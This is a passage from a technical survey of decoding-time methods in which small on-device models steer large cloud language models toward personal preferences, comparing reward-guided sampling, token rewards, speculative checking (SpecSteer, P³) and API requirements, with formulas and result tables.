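| ARGS (scores 40 tokens at every step) | 128 | 5,120 | 238.7 |
| TreeBoN (prunes weak answers early) | 856 | 45 | 96.2 |
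| Cascade Reward Sampling | 833 | 39 | 75.8 |

Cascade Reward Sampling took 68 per cent less time than best-of-20 with Llama 7B and 80 per cent less with Mistral 7B. Compared with TreeBoN, it took 21 per cent less time with Llama and 24 per cent less with Mistral. With Llama, it still used 6.5 times as many large-model passes as generating a single answer. GPT-4 rated its answers 6.28 out of 10, against 5.80 for best-of-20 and 5.26 without guidance, but the ratings were for general helpfulness and harmlessness, not for how well the answers matched individual users' preferences.

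Li and colleagues ran both models on one graphics card. Most research on reward-guided decoding also keeps both models on one server, so splitting them between a phone and a data centre is an extrapolation. In a split version, the server could divide the text into segments and the phone could score them. The provider would not have to reveal any token scores, but it would have to let the phone reject a segment and request another. Llama's 39 reward scores for a 128-token answer would require about 39 exchanges between the phone and the server, unless the server sent several alternatives at once. Each acceptance or rejection would also give the provider a hint about the user's preferences. For example, if the phone kept rejecting segments about meat, the provider could infer that the user probably doesn't want meat suggested.

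### Why half an answer is hard to score

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of complete answers, one preferred ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), by maximising

$$\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

None of the reward model's training texts stops mid-sentence, so its score for a fragment can be arbitrary. For example, "Instead of chicken, use" might score badly because it mentions chicken, even though a vegetarian dish follows.

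Even a perfect judge of the words on the page would miss something, because the worth of a fragment depends on how the cloud model will finish it. A value function measures this as the average final reward over all possible endings:

$$V(x, y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) \mid y_{<t}\right]$$

Suppose the cloud model follows "roast" with chicken 90 per cent of the time and squash 10 per cent, and follows "stir-fried" with chicken 20 per cent of the time and tofu 80 per cent. If chicken has a reward of −2 and the others +1, the values, or average rewards, are −1.7 for "roast" and 0.4 for "stir-fried". Steering by value makes "roast" less likely before chicken appears, which proxy-tuning's token-by-token rule does not do. The exact KL-regularised optimum replaces the average with $\beta\log\mathbb{E}[\exp(r/\beta)]$. With $\beta=1$ this gives −0.93 and 0.79, a milder penalty for "roast" because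 the steering can still favour squash at the next step.

One way to estimate the value is to complete the answer after every candidate token and score the results, but this is very slow. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal et al.) instead trains a separate scorer to predict the value of a partial answer. ARGS (Khanov et al.) avoids this extra training by applying an ordinary reward model to every partial answer and using its scores to adjust the token probabilities. GenARM (Xu, Sehwag et al., 2024) attributes inaccuracies in ARGS to scoring partial answers this way. Li et al. found that this scoring works much better at the ends of their segments, where the reward model's scores were nearly as accurate as its scores for complete answers.

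### PAD: token rewards for a stated preference

Another solution is to train a model that gives every token its own reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD* (short for personalized alignment at decoding-time), do this with the log-ratio between a trained model and its untrained original, as in emulated fine-tuning. They add weights that depend on the user:

$$R(p,s,a) = w_p^\top\,\phi(s,a), \qquad \phi(s,a)=\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

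Here $s$ is the request and the text so far, $a$ is a candidate token, and $p$ is a written preference such as "expert and comprehensive". The features $\phi$ describe the token, and the weights $w_p$ represent how much someone with preference $p$ wants each feature. Only the weights differ between users.

Training uses pairs of answers labelled with a preference and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(w_p^\top\Big(\sum_t\beta\,\phi(s_t^w,a_t^w)-\sum_t\beta\,\phi(s_t^l,a_t^l)\Big)\right)\right]$$

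so that the preferred answer's tokens earn a higher total than those of the rejected one. It has two stages:

1. The developers copy a starting model, keep the original fixed as the reference, and add a layer that will convert preferences into weights. With all weights set to 1, they train the copy on the pairs to learn general features.
2. They freeze the copy and train only the added layer, so that the weights fit each pair's stated preference.

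To generate an answer, the software proceeds as follows:

1. It computes $w_p$ from the user's preference.
2. The base model computes its next-token distribution $P$, and the software keeps the $k$ most probable tokens.
3. The reward model computes $w_p^\top\phi(s,a)$ for each of these tokens.
4. The software picks the token with the highest value of $\log P(a)+\beta\,w_p^\top\phi(s,a)$.
5. It adds the token to the answer and returns to step 2, until the answer ends or reaches its maximum length.

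The experiments used $k=10$ and $\beta=1$. In step 4 a larger $\beta$ means stronger steering, the reverse of its role in the usual formula.

Chen and colleagues tested PAD mainly on Llama-3-8B, asking for helpful, harmless or humorous answers. When they asked for one quality at a time, PAD's answers beat the unguided ones in 84 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4 on one set of requests and 80 per cent on another. Putting the preference in the prompt instead achieved 78 and 75 per cent. When they asked for all three qualities together, PAD achieved 78 and 69 per cent, and prompting achieved 76 and 60 per cent. PAD also had a higher win rate than prompting on all eight combinations of qualities that were absent from its training, such as expert, informative and creative.

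The same reward model can also choose among complete answers, which allows a direct comparison with best-of-n:

| | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 1.06 | 0.83 | −0.92 | 120 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.21 | 1.09 | −0.78 | 1,250 |
| PAD | 1.34 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 256 |

Best-of-10 did slightly better on harmlessness but hardly made the answers funnier, presumably because the base model seldom jokes, so ten answers contain few jokes to choose from. PAD could build up humour token by token. Generating the ten answers in parallel on a server could save time, but the server would still have to compute all ten.

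PAD's reward model has 8B parameters, as many as the main base model and four times as many as the smallest one tested, so these results do not show that a small model can guide a large one. Running it took about 17 gigabytes of additional memory, more than a typical phone has in total. If the reward model ran on a phone and the base model on a server, each token would also require a round trip to get the base model's ten most likely tokens and their probabilities.

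### Smaller and simpler token rewards

GenARM simplifies the reward. Xu and colleagues train a language model $\pi_r$ whose log-probabilities serve directly as token rewards:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t\log\pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The training data are ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers. During generation, the software multiplies the two models' distributions:

$$\pi(y_t) \propto P(y_t)\,\pi_r(y_t)^{1/\beta}$$

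There is no untrained copy to subtract, so each token takes one pass through each model. In one example, a reward model trained for harmlessness gave high rewards to "respect" and "kind" and low ones to "ignore" and "cruel". Xu and colleagues prove that this kind of reward can lead the large model to any distribution that a conventional reward model could. The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, but training on a limited number of comparisons may not find it.

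*GenARM* reports that a 7B reward model can guide a 70B language model. This size gap is closer to the one between phone and cloud models, although 7B is still too large for most phones. To handle several preferences at once, GenARM runs a separate reward model for each and weights their outputs. *PARM* (2025) needs only one reward model because, according to *UniARM* (2026), it applies the weighting within that model's own parameters. PARM could therefore run on a device that doesn't have enough memory for several reward models.

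A far smaller judge is the 160M classifier that Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLIPer*, use to steer Tulu-7B, a model about 44 times its size. The classifier estimates the probability that a text belongs to a category $c$, such as "playful", and the software applies Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y_t)\propto P(y_t)\;p(c\mid y_{\le t},x)^{\alpha}$$

CLIPer's classifier returns a table of probabilities for all possible next tokens and all categories in one pass, so it doesn't have to run once for every token in the vocabulary. Su and colleagues trained it on every prefix of texts that fitted a known category, so it learned to judge unfinished text. CLIPer combines preferences by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the preferences are independent.

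The tests covered six preferences: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. CLIPer beat the unguided model in 83 per cent of comparisons, averaged over two sets of requests and two automatic judges. Against a model with the preferences in its prompt, it won only 53.0 per cent of comparisons with one preference, 50.5 per cent with two and 53.2 per cent with three. Six doctoral students compared answers to 50 requests for elementary, playful and concise text, and chose CLIPer more often, 65.3 per cent of the time. A 1B classifier was no more accurate than the 160M one.

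A classifier this small would fit on any modern phone. But a user who is willing to send the word "concise" to the provider can get nearly the same result with almost no extra computation. Classifier guidance would be more useful for preferences that the user wants to hide or cannot put into words, and CLIPer did not test either kind.

### Inferring a reward from 50 to 100 choices

Most people cannot fully describe what they like, but they can choose between two answers. However, a conventional reward model needs many of these choices to learn a user's preferences. In *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reward models with 1B and 2B parameters trained on fewer than 500 examples correctly predicted a simulated user's choices less than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

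Drift reduces the problem to finding a few dozen weights. It starts with a list of attributes such as "emotional", "concise" and "technical", 41 in all. To rate an answer for "emotional", a small model $\pi$ computes the answer's probability twice, once with the prompt "You are an emotional AI assistant" ($s_i$) and once with "You are an AI assistant" ($s_0$):

$$r_i(y\mid x)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,s_i)}{\pi(y\mid x,s_0)}$$

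This is the same comparison of two prompts that CoSteer makes, with a general attribute in place of the user's context. For each pair of answers the user has compared, the software subtracts the rejected answer's ratings from those of the preferred one. It then looks for weights $p$, scaled to length 1, that make the weighted total of these differences as large as possible. The solution takes no training. If $d_i$ is the sum of the differences for attribute $i$, then

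$$p_i=\frac{d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j d_j^2}}$$

For example, totals of 3 for "concise" and −4 for "emotional" give weights of 0.6 and −0.8. A new choice only changes the totals. But because the method is simple, two attributes that mean almost the same thing, such as "concise" and "brief", would both get full credit for the same preference.

During generation, the software adds the weighted differences to the large model's logits $h^{\text{LLM}}$:

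$$h=h^{\text{LLM}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i p_i\,(h^i-h^{\text{base}})$$

where $h^i$ and $h^{\text{base}}$ are the small model's logits with and without attribute $i$ in its prompt. Kim and colleagues kept seven attributes for this stage, so the small model runs eight times per token, and the two models must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

With 50 examples, Drift predicted choices better than a conventional reward model trained on 500. The researchers then had a 1B Llama model steer an 8B one and a 2B Gemma model steer a 9B one, using 100 examples per simulated user. These are the shares of comparisons each method won against the unsteered large model, according to GPT-4 playing the user:

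| | Llama 8B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 63% | 63% |
| Best-of-10 | 54% | 53% |
| ARGS | 50% | 51% |

The methods in the table differ in both their reward models and how they use them. Best-of-10 and ARGS used conventional reward models, which predicted preferences poorly after training on the same 100 examples. Best-of-10 might have done much better with Drift's weights, and it would need only one round trip between phone and server.

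There is less evidence from real people. Kim and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of human ratings unrelated to the privacy system of the same name, and found six users with more than 50 comparisons each. Conventional reward models did little better than chance for these users, while Drift predicted their preferences well from 40 examples. The inferred weights also made sense. For someone who used language models only to learn a language, "concise" ranked high and "old-fashioned" and "proverb" ranked very low. But the average PRISM user gave only 19.5 comparisons, and the researchers could not ask the six users whether they liked the steered answers.

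### Pushing a weak reward too hard

A reward model only estimates what the user wants, so picking the candidate with the highest score favors answers that the model overrates. As a result, a worse reward model can appear to give a bigger improvement. Suppose the score is an answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16 then raises the score by 2.5 on average and the true quality by 1.25. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead, the score rises by 5.6 but the quality by only 0.56.

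Stronger optimisation can even make the text worse if it exploits a flaw in the reward model. A reward model that associates "vegan" with this user might give its top score to a recipe that repeats the word in every line. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

Chen and colleagues saw a mild form of it when they increased $\beta$ in PAD. All the reward scores rose at first, but beyond a certain strength those for helpfulness and harmlessness fell. They suggest that the steering had pulled the text too far from the base model's knowledge. In Li and colleagues' tests with Mistral 7B, changing from best-of-20 to Cascade Reward Sampling raised the reward model's own score from 7.61 to 12.49, while GPT-4's rating rose only from 7.45 to 7.65. The scales differ, but GPT-4's ratings reflected little of the apparent improvement.

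Small reward models seem less reliable. When Li and colleagues replaced their 7B reward model with a 3B one, GPT-4 rated the answers from Cascade Reward Sampling 5.48, barely above the 5.26 for unguided Llama 7B in the main test. The score for ARGS fell to 3.49, well below the unguided model's. ARGS uses the reward at every token, so errors in the reward have many more chances to affect its answers, although a mismatch between the two models' tokenizers may also have contributed.

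Results from 2025 and 2026 agree, though the researchers did not set out to measure over-optimisation. Kim and colleagues used a reward model trained on 100 examples to retrain the large model by reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 preferred the retrained model to the original only 45 to 46 per cent of the time. With the same kind of weak reward, best-of-10 was preferred more than 50 per cent of the time. Drift raised the average entropy of the next-token distribution from 0.27 to 0.63 bits, which makes unreliable tokens more likely, so the researchers recommend sampling only from the most probable tokens.

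Su and colleagues compared CLIPer with models each fine-tuned for a single preference, and the result depended on which model judged the answers. The reward model that had selected CLIPer's training data favoured CLIPer in 79 and 71 per cent of comparisons on the two sets of requests, but GPT-4o-mini did so in only 40 and 42 per cent. Su and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models had learned from GPT-4's preferences, so each judge may have favoured the method closest to its own preferences. Either way, a high score from the reward model that shaped the answers is weak evidence that anyone else will like them.

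A device with only a few dozen examples of its user's choices has good reason to steer cautiously. With 16 candidates, best-of-n keeps the KL divergence for the whole answer to at most 1.835 nats. Token-level steering has no such cap, and an average shift of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 30 nats over a 300-token recipe. PAD chooses only among the ten most probable tokens, which at least excludes words that are implausible under the cloud model. Cascade Reward Sampling limits steering by accepting any segment that reaches the target score instead of looking for the highest one.

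## Letting the small model write some of the tokens

Combining token scores requires both models to run on every token. Alternatively, each model can write part of the answer. The small model can supply single words, write the opening, or draft a few tokens at a time for the large model to check.

### Single words where the large model is unsure

In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) used a small chat model to make a large base model follow instructions. They first compared base models with their chat versions and found that the most probable next token differs mainly where the base model gives no token a high probability. On maths problems, when the top token of the 70B Llama 2 base model had a probability below 0.1, the chat version had a different top token more than 90 per cent of the time.

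Their method follows from this. The base model writes as usual until its next-token distribution $P$ has no clear favourite:

$$\max_a P(a) < \gamma$$

The small chat model then writes one word, and the base model continues from there. The threshold $\gamma$ was 0.4 for Llama 2 and 0.3 for the other two model families. Since the small model adds whole words, the two models can have different tokenizers.

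The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on 11 tests of maths, reasoning and general knowledge:

| Large and small models | Large base model | Small chat model | Nudging | Large chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70B and 7B | 33.8 | 42.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 2, 27B and 2B | 12.4 | 55.7 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo, 7B and 1B | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

On a smaller sample of questions, Nudging beat proxy-tuning by 5 to 10 points. The small model usually wrote about 10 per cent of the tokens, mostly formatting and linking words such as "Great" or "1.". Enlarging the base model improved the results a lot, but enlarging the small model hardly helped.

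"Alignment" in this work means following instructions, which commercial cloud models already do. Using the method for personal preferences would be an extension, and the threshold rule does not suit it well, because a cloud model with no information about the user can still give the wrong token a high probability. In the three-food example, the cloud model gives steak a probability of 0.60. That is above both thresholds, so the small model would never write the word, even with a vegetarian's whole order history in its prompt. Fei and colleagues suggest that custom rules or information from the small model could help decide when the small model should write a token, but they did not test this.

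### The opening of the answer

In weak-to-strong decoding, the small model writes the beginning of the answer and the large model writes the rest. Song, Wei and colleagues (*Well Begun is Half Done*, 2025) based the method on an experiment with more than 700 requests. For each request, they took the first 100 tokens of a good answer and had base models write nine other openings. The base models gave the good openings only middling probability, although these openings tended to lead to better answers. Once a base model had a good opening in its input, the rest of the good answer became much more predictable, with the biggest change in the first few tokens.

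The small model therefore drafts an answer $y$ to the request $x$, up to 512 tokens long. The large model reads the draft and computes its own probability for each token. It takes over at the first position $k$ where the geometric mean of the last $w$ probabilities reaches a threshold:

$$\left[\prod_{j=k-w+1}^{k} P(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})\right]^{1/w} \ge \gamma$$

The default settings are $w = 6$ and $\gamma = 0.8$. The large model keeps the draft up to that point and discards the rest.

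Song and colleagues trained a 3B Llama model, Pilot-3B, for general helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, using answers to about 31,000 requests. With Pilot-3B writing the openings, the 70B Llama 3.1 base model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions, rose from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. Aligner raised it to 4.7 per cent and best-of-n to 5.7, while Cascade Reward Sampling lowered it to 2.3. Accuracy on maths problems stayed about the same, at 82.5 per cent compared with 82.3.

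It is unclear how much of the higher win rate came from the large model, because the main comparison does not include Pilot-3B alone, and the win rate rose when stricter settings made Pilot-3B write more of each answer. On maths, the model that finishes the answer matters more. Pilot-3B alone solved 77.3 per cent of the problems, and a 2B Gemma base model alone solved 33.6 per cent. When Pilot-3B wrote the openings and Gemma finished the answers, the pair solved 39.1 per cent.

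Song and colleagues did not test individual preferences. A device model could put a preference in the opening of an answer, for example by starting a recipe with "Here is a mushroom dish that takes half an hour". The cloud model would probably then stay with mushrooms. But it would not have the information to sign the user's emails "Tx, M.", because the sign-off comes long after the device model stops writing.

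The switching rule would handle personal details in the opening fairly well. Six probabilities with a geometric mean of 0.8 multiply to 0.26, so a friend's name to which the cloud model gives a probability of 0.01 delays the switch until the name leaves the six-token window. The device model can therefore finish a personal passage. But its mistakes delay the switch in the same way, and the cloud model then has to continue from them because it cannot change the opening.

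### Why the standard check removes personal details

Speculative decoding saves time because the large model checks the small model's whole draft in one pass, which is much faster than generating the tokens one by one. If the small model draws a token $a$ from its distribution $q$, the software accepts it with probability $\min(1, P(a)/q(a))$, where $P$ is the large model's distribution. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(0, P(a) - q(a))$. These two rules give exactly the large model's distribution, however poor the drafts are, so the quality of the text doesn't suffer. The time saved depends on how many draft tokens are accepted. *Hybrid Verified Decoding* (2026) explains that when only a few are, the work of drafting and checking yields little progress.

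This exactness becomes a problem when only the small model has the personal context. As with CoSteer, $q_C$ and $q$ are the device model's distributions with and without that context. In the three-food example, the device model drafts tofu half the time, but the check accepts it only one time in five, because the cloud model gives tofu a probability of 0.10 and the device model gives it 0.50. The check accepts salad three times in four and steak every time. A rejected draft is always replaced with steak, the only food that the cloud model rates higher than the device model does. The vegetarian therefore gets steak 60 per cent of the time, salad 30 and tofu 10, which are the cloud model's original probabilities, so her profile has had no effect.

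Yuan, Du and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Answer-Only Disclosure*, using questions about private documents. A 0.5B model with access to the documents drafted the answers, and a 7B model that had only the questions checked them. On a word-overlap score from 0 to 1, the pair scored 0.266 on one set of questions and 0.104 on another. The 7B model alone scored 0.262 and 0.097 without the documents, and 0.428 and 0.354 with them. The server also receives the drafts it rejects, which creates a separate privacy problem.

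### How SpecSteer changes the check

Lv and colleagues keep the cycle of drafting and checking in SpecSteer, but they change the distribution that the check aims to produce. Their target is the cloud model's distribution adjusted by the small model's response to the context:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(a)\,\frac{q_C(a)}{q(a)}, \qquad Z = \sum_b P(b)\,\frac{q_C(b)}{q(b)}$$

This is the same adjustment as in CoSteer, with a strength of 1. The device model drafts tokens from $q_C$. To produce $\pi^*$ instead of $P$, the software should accept a token with probability $\min(1, \pi^*(a)/q_C(a))$, and here the personalised distribution cancels:

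$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{q_C(a)} = \frac{P(a)\,q_C(a)}{Z\,q(a)\,q_C(a)} = \frac{P(a)}{Z\,q(a)}$$

The personal context cancels out of the check because it has already influenced the draft. If the context makes a token five times more likely in the target, the device model also drafts it five times as often. The check therefore only has to compare the cloud model with the small model without context.

The constant $Z$ still depends on $q_C$, so Lv and colleagues replace it with a fixed number $\lambda$:

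$$\alpha(a) = \min\left(1, \frac{P(a)}{\lambda\,q(a)}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the three foods have these chances of passing:

| | Steak | Salad | Tofu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud model, $P$ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Device model without context, $q$ | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Device model with context, $q_C$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by the standard check | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Accepted by SpecSteer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

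SpecSteer accepts a drafted "tofu" half the time, compared with one time in five under the standard check. It still rejects some of these drafts because the small model gives "tofu" twice the probability that the cloud model does, even without the user's history. The restaurant name "Gino's" usually passes because both models give it about the same low probability without her history. A baking time of 20 hours usually fails if the small model would have produced it for any user and the cloud model would not.

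After a rejection, SpecSteer does not fall back on the cloud model's own distribution, which would bring back the steak. It adds the small model's response to the context to the cloud model's logits and draws a replacement from the result:

$$h_{\text{rec}}(a) = h_{\text{cloud}}(a) + \beta\left[h_C(a) - h_0(a)\right]$$

Here $h_C$ and $h_0$ are the small model's logits with and without the context. With the default $\beta = 1$, the replacement comes from $\pi^*$, which gives steak a probability of 0.16, salad 0.52 and tofu 0.32.

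Because $q_C$ cancels, the check cannot distinguish a correct personal detail from an invented one. If the device model wrongly gives the restaurant's name as "Gina's", the two models without context probably assign that name about equally low probabilities, as they do the correct name, so it passes just as easily.

### Where SpecSteer is approximate

Sampling exactly from the target would require $\lambda$ to equal $Z$ at every position, but $\lambda$ is fixed, while $Z$ (0.77 in the example) changes from token to token. If $\lambda$ is too low, the check accepts too many drafts. With the paper's default of 0.5, all three foods always pass, so the cloud model has no effect and the user gets the small model's own distribution. A token can fail only if the cloud model's probability for it is less than $\lambda$ times the small model's probability without context. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the cloud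 model's probability must be less than a tenth of the small model's.

The replacement step is also approximate. An exact method would draw the replacement in proportion to $\max(0, \pi^*(a) - q_C(a))$, which is zero for tofu, so it would never pick tofu again after rejecting it. SpecSteer draws from the whole of $\pi^*$ and picks tofu again 32 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the two errors happen to be small in this example, and the final probabilities for steak, salad and tofu (0.14, 0.53 and 0.33) are close to the target. Other distributions could give a much worse match.

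It is also unclear whether the experiments ran the algorithm as described. The algorithm accepts and replaces tokens at random, but Lv and colleagues report that all their experiments used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

### Which machine holds which probabilities

The paper's algorithm reads as though one computer had all three distributions. An appendix on deployment divides the work between the device and the server:

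1. The device runs the small model with the personal context. It sends the drafted tokens to the server and keeps $q_C$ to itself.
2. The server runs the cloud model and its own copy of the small model without the context. It therefore has both $P$ and $q$, and it carries out the check.
3. If the tokens pass, the server sends a brief confirmation.
4. If one fails, the server computes $h_{\text{cloud}} - \beta h_0$ for every token and sends the 32 highest values.
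5. The device adds $\beta h_C$ to these values and draws the replacement.

The server therefore does the checking, and the device does the recovery. The server receives tokens drawn from the personalised distribution but never the distribution itself, and the device never receives the cloud model's full distribution.

Taken literally, step 4 could choose the wrong 32 tokens. A token gets a high value when the cloud model gives it many times the probability that the small model does, even if both probabilities are tiny. Suppose the cloud model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a billion and the small model gives it one in a trillion. With log-probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the symbol's value is 6.9, compared with 0.18 for steak and −0.69 for tofu. In a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, symbols like this could fill the whole list, and the device would have to pick one of them.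 Choosing the 32 tokens with the highest cloud probabilities would avoid this problem. Lv and colleagues do not report how shortening the list affects quality.

### Results on personal writing

Lv and colleagues tested SpecSteer on the three LongLaMP tasks with four pairs of models. The device model had retrieved texts by the same user, and the cloud model had only the request. These are the ROUGE-1 scores:

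| Device and cloud models | Method | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | Device model with context | 39.89 | 23.18 | 25.50 |
| | Cloud model without context | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| | SpecSteer | 41.35 | 33.03 | 30.79 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B and 32B | Device model with context | 36.81 | 26.39 | 24.53 |
| | Cloud model without context | 38.50 | 31.73 | 29.14 |
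| | SpecSteer | 39.73 | 32.70 | 30.22 |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | Device model with context | 41.38 | 32.77 | 29.02 |
| | Cloud model without context | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| | SpecSteer | 43.91 | 34.81 | 29.40 |
| Llama 1B and 8B | Device model with context | 37.89 | 30.53 | 23.14 |
| | Cloud model without context | 39.04 | 31.71 | 27.84 |
| | SpecSteer | 39.54 | 31.88 | 24.29 |

SpecSteer beat both models working separately in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and in 11 of 12 on ROUGE-L. Most of the gains were between one and three points. The one large loss was on topic writing with the Llama pair, where the cloud model alone scored 3.55 points higher.

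The paper also compares SpecSteer with seven other personalisation methods, including PAD, and SpecSteer outperforms them all on all three tasks. However, those methods improved only the 0.6B device model, and the 32B model without context outscored every one of them on ROUGE-1. The quality tables omit a more useful comparison, the 32B model with the user's context, which would show how much of the possible improvement SpecSteer achieves.

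CoSteer, which steers every token, scored slightly higher than SpecSteer on abstracts (41.98) and topic writing (31.26) and slightly lower on reviews (32.73). In this comparison, CoSteer raised the topic-writing score from 29.46 to 31.26, but in the *CoSteer* paper the same method with the same two models lowered ROUGE-1 from 29.01 to 26.75. The experimental setups may differ, but SpecSteer's gains are also about two points, and they need independent confirmation if CoSteer's results can vary this much between papers.

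### What affects the quality

Changing $\lambda$ for the Qwen3 0.6B and 32B pair shows how much the check contributes:

| $\lambda$ | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing | Drafted tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 41.85 | 33.68 | 30.45 | 37–43% |
| 0.5 | 41.35 | 33.03 | 30.79 | 53–57% |
| 0.1 | 41.16 | 32.38 | 29.85 | 74–86% |
| 0.01 | 40.85 | 32.00 | 29.17 | 77–87% |

A looser check generally lowers the scores, presumably because more of the text comes from the weaker model. The paper's main quality results use the default setting, but its headline speedup of 2.36 times comes from $\lambda = 0.1$. Even with the loosest check, $\lambda = 0.01$, which accepted 82 per cent of the drafted tokens, SpecSteer scored 32.00 on reviews, far above the 23.18 that the device model scored alone. As in Nudging, a few well-placed tokens from another model seem to change the whole text, perhaps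 because they stop the small model from repeating itself or drifting off topic.

The check works well even when the prompt contains irrelevant context. When the researchers added unrelated texts to the device model's prompt, the model scored 23.54 on reviews when used by itself and 31.78 with SpecSteer, slightly above the cloud model's 31.18.

Bad fine-tuning does much more damage. The researchers replaced retrieval with LoRA, which made the 0.6B model worse at these tasks:

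| ROUGE-1 | Abstracts | Reviews | Topic writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 0.6B model | 33.01 | 22.22 | 14.20 |
| 32B model without context | 40.18 | 31.18 | 29.46 |
| SpecSteer | 34.25 | 26.28 | 16.75 |

Lv and colleagues emphasise that SpecSteer improved on the fine-tuned model. But on topic writing, the cloud model alone scored almost 13 points higher than SpecSteer. This may be because the check compares the cloud model with an untuned copy of the small model, so it doesn't directly measure how fine-tuning has changed the model that writes the drafts. If fine-tuning makes a bad token likely, the token still passes when the cloud model and the untuned copy give it about the same low probability.

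The choice of device model can matter more than whether the two models belong to the same family. The 8B Llama model scored 29.57 on topic writing with drafts from Qwen3 0.6B and 24.29 with drafts from the 1B Llama model. To combine models with different tokenizers, SpecSteer has each model score the drafted text using its own tokenizer and does the recovery step on bytes instead of tokens.

Lv and colleagues also report that SpecSteer works well with any recovery strength $\beta$ from 0.5 to 2. But in each of their table's six columns, one for each task and measure, the scores for the four strengths in this range all have the same second decimal. For ROUGE-1 on abstracts, for example, they are 41.55, 41.35, 40.15 and 41.95. Separately measured averages would almost never agree like this, so the table is weak evidence about $\beta$ until someone reproduces it.

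### Checking the cloud model's draft on the device

If the device does the checking, the check can use the personal context directly. Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation*, describe such a method, called P³. The cloud model drafts ten tokens from the request alone. For each drafted token $a$, the device model compares its own probability with that of its favourite token $a^*$, and accepts the draft if

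$$\frac{q_C(a)}{q_C(a^*)} \ge \tau$$

with $\tau = 0.05$. At the first token that fails, it writes $a^*$ instead, discards the rest of the draft and returns control to the cloud model. Unlike speculative decoding, P³ does not try to reproduce either model's distribution. The cloud model writes most of the text, and the device model only steps in when a token fits the user badly.

Salemi and Zamani tested P³ on LaMP-QA, a collection of 2,830 questions from real users, each with a list of points that a good answer for that user should cover. A 32B model judged how well the answers covered the points, on a scale from 0 to 1:

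| Cloud and device models | Device model with context | Cloud model without context | P³ | Cloud model with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B and 3B | 0.395 | 0.424 | 0.462 | 0.492 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 4B | 0.535 | 0.546 | 0.587 | 0.640 |

The paper reports that P³ achieves 90.3 to 95.7 per cent of the performance of the cloud model with full context, depending on the dataset and the models. But the cloud model already achieves about 86 per cent on average without any context, so the improvement is smaller than it appears. P³ closed 56 per cent of the gap between no context and full context for the Qwen pair, and 43 per cent for the Gemma pair. The device model wrote about 9 per cent of the tokens, nearly the same share as in Nudging.

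The low threshold keeps the device model from interfering too often, but it also lets some unwanted tokens through. In the three-food example, the device model with the vegetarian's history gives steak a probability of 0.10 and tofu, its most likely token, 0.50. The ratio is 0.2, which is above the threshold of 0.05, so P³ would accept steak. It would reject steak only if the device model gave it a probability below 0.025.

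## What the cloud provider must expose

P³ needs only text from the cloud model, while CoSteer needs the cloud model's score for every token in the vocabulary at each generation step. A user can run either method only if the provider's API returns the output that method needs.

Every interface returns text, and a caller can collect several answers by repeating a request. Some interfaces also return log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. Most methods that intervene during generation also need an interface that lets the cloud model continue from text it did not generate. For example, once the device has replaced "steak" with "salad", the cloud model must generate the next token to follow "salad".

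The table assumes that the provider runs only the cloud model and the device does the rest, except where noted.

| Method | What the cloud model must supply | Must it continue text from the device? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference agents | Text | No |
| Advisor | Text | No |
| Aligner | Text | No |
| CoGenesis, outline version | Text | No |
| Minion and MinionS | Text | No |
| PRISM (privacy system) | Text | No |
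| Best-of-n | Several answers | No |
| UserAlign | Several answers | No |
| Stream Aligner | Text, one sentence at a time | Yes |
| P³ | Text, ten tokens at a time | Yes |
| Cascade Reward Sampling | Text in segments, cut according to the entropy of the full distribution | Yes |
| Nudging | The highest token probability at each step | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong decoding | The probability of each token in the device's draft | Yes |
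| PAD | The 10 highest token probabilities | Yes |
| ARGS | The 40 highest token probabilities | Yes |
| SpecSteer | A check of each draft, run on the server beside a copy of the small model, and 32 scores after a rejection | Yes |
| Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning | The full distribution | Yes |
| Intermediate Proxy Tuning | The full distribution | Yes |
| CPT | The full distribution, and scores for every training text | Yes |
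| CoGenesis, fused version | The full distribution | Yes |
| CoSteer | The full distribution | Yes |
| GenARM | The full distribution | Yes |
| Drift | The full distribution | Yes |
| CLIPer | The full distribution | Yes |
| Linear Alignment, Context Steering and Amulet | The full distribution, with and without the personal context in the prompt | Yes |
| ExPO | The parameters from before and after alignment training | No |

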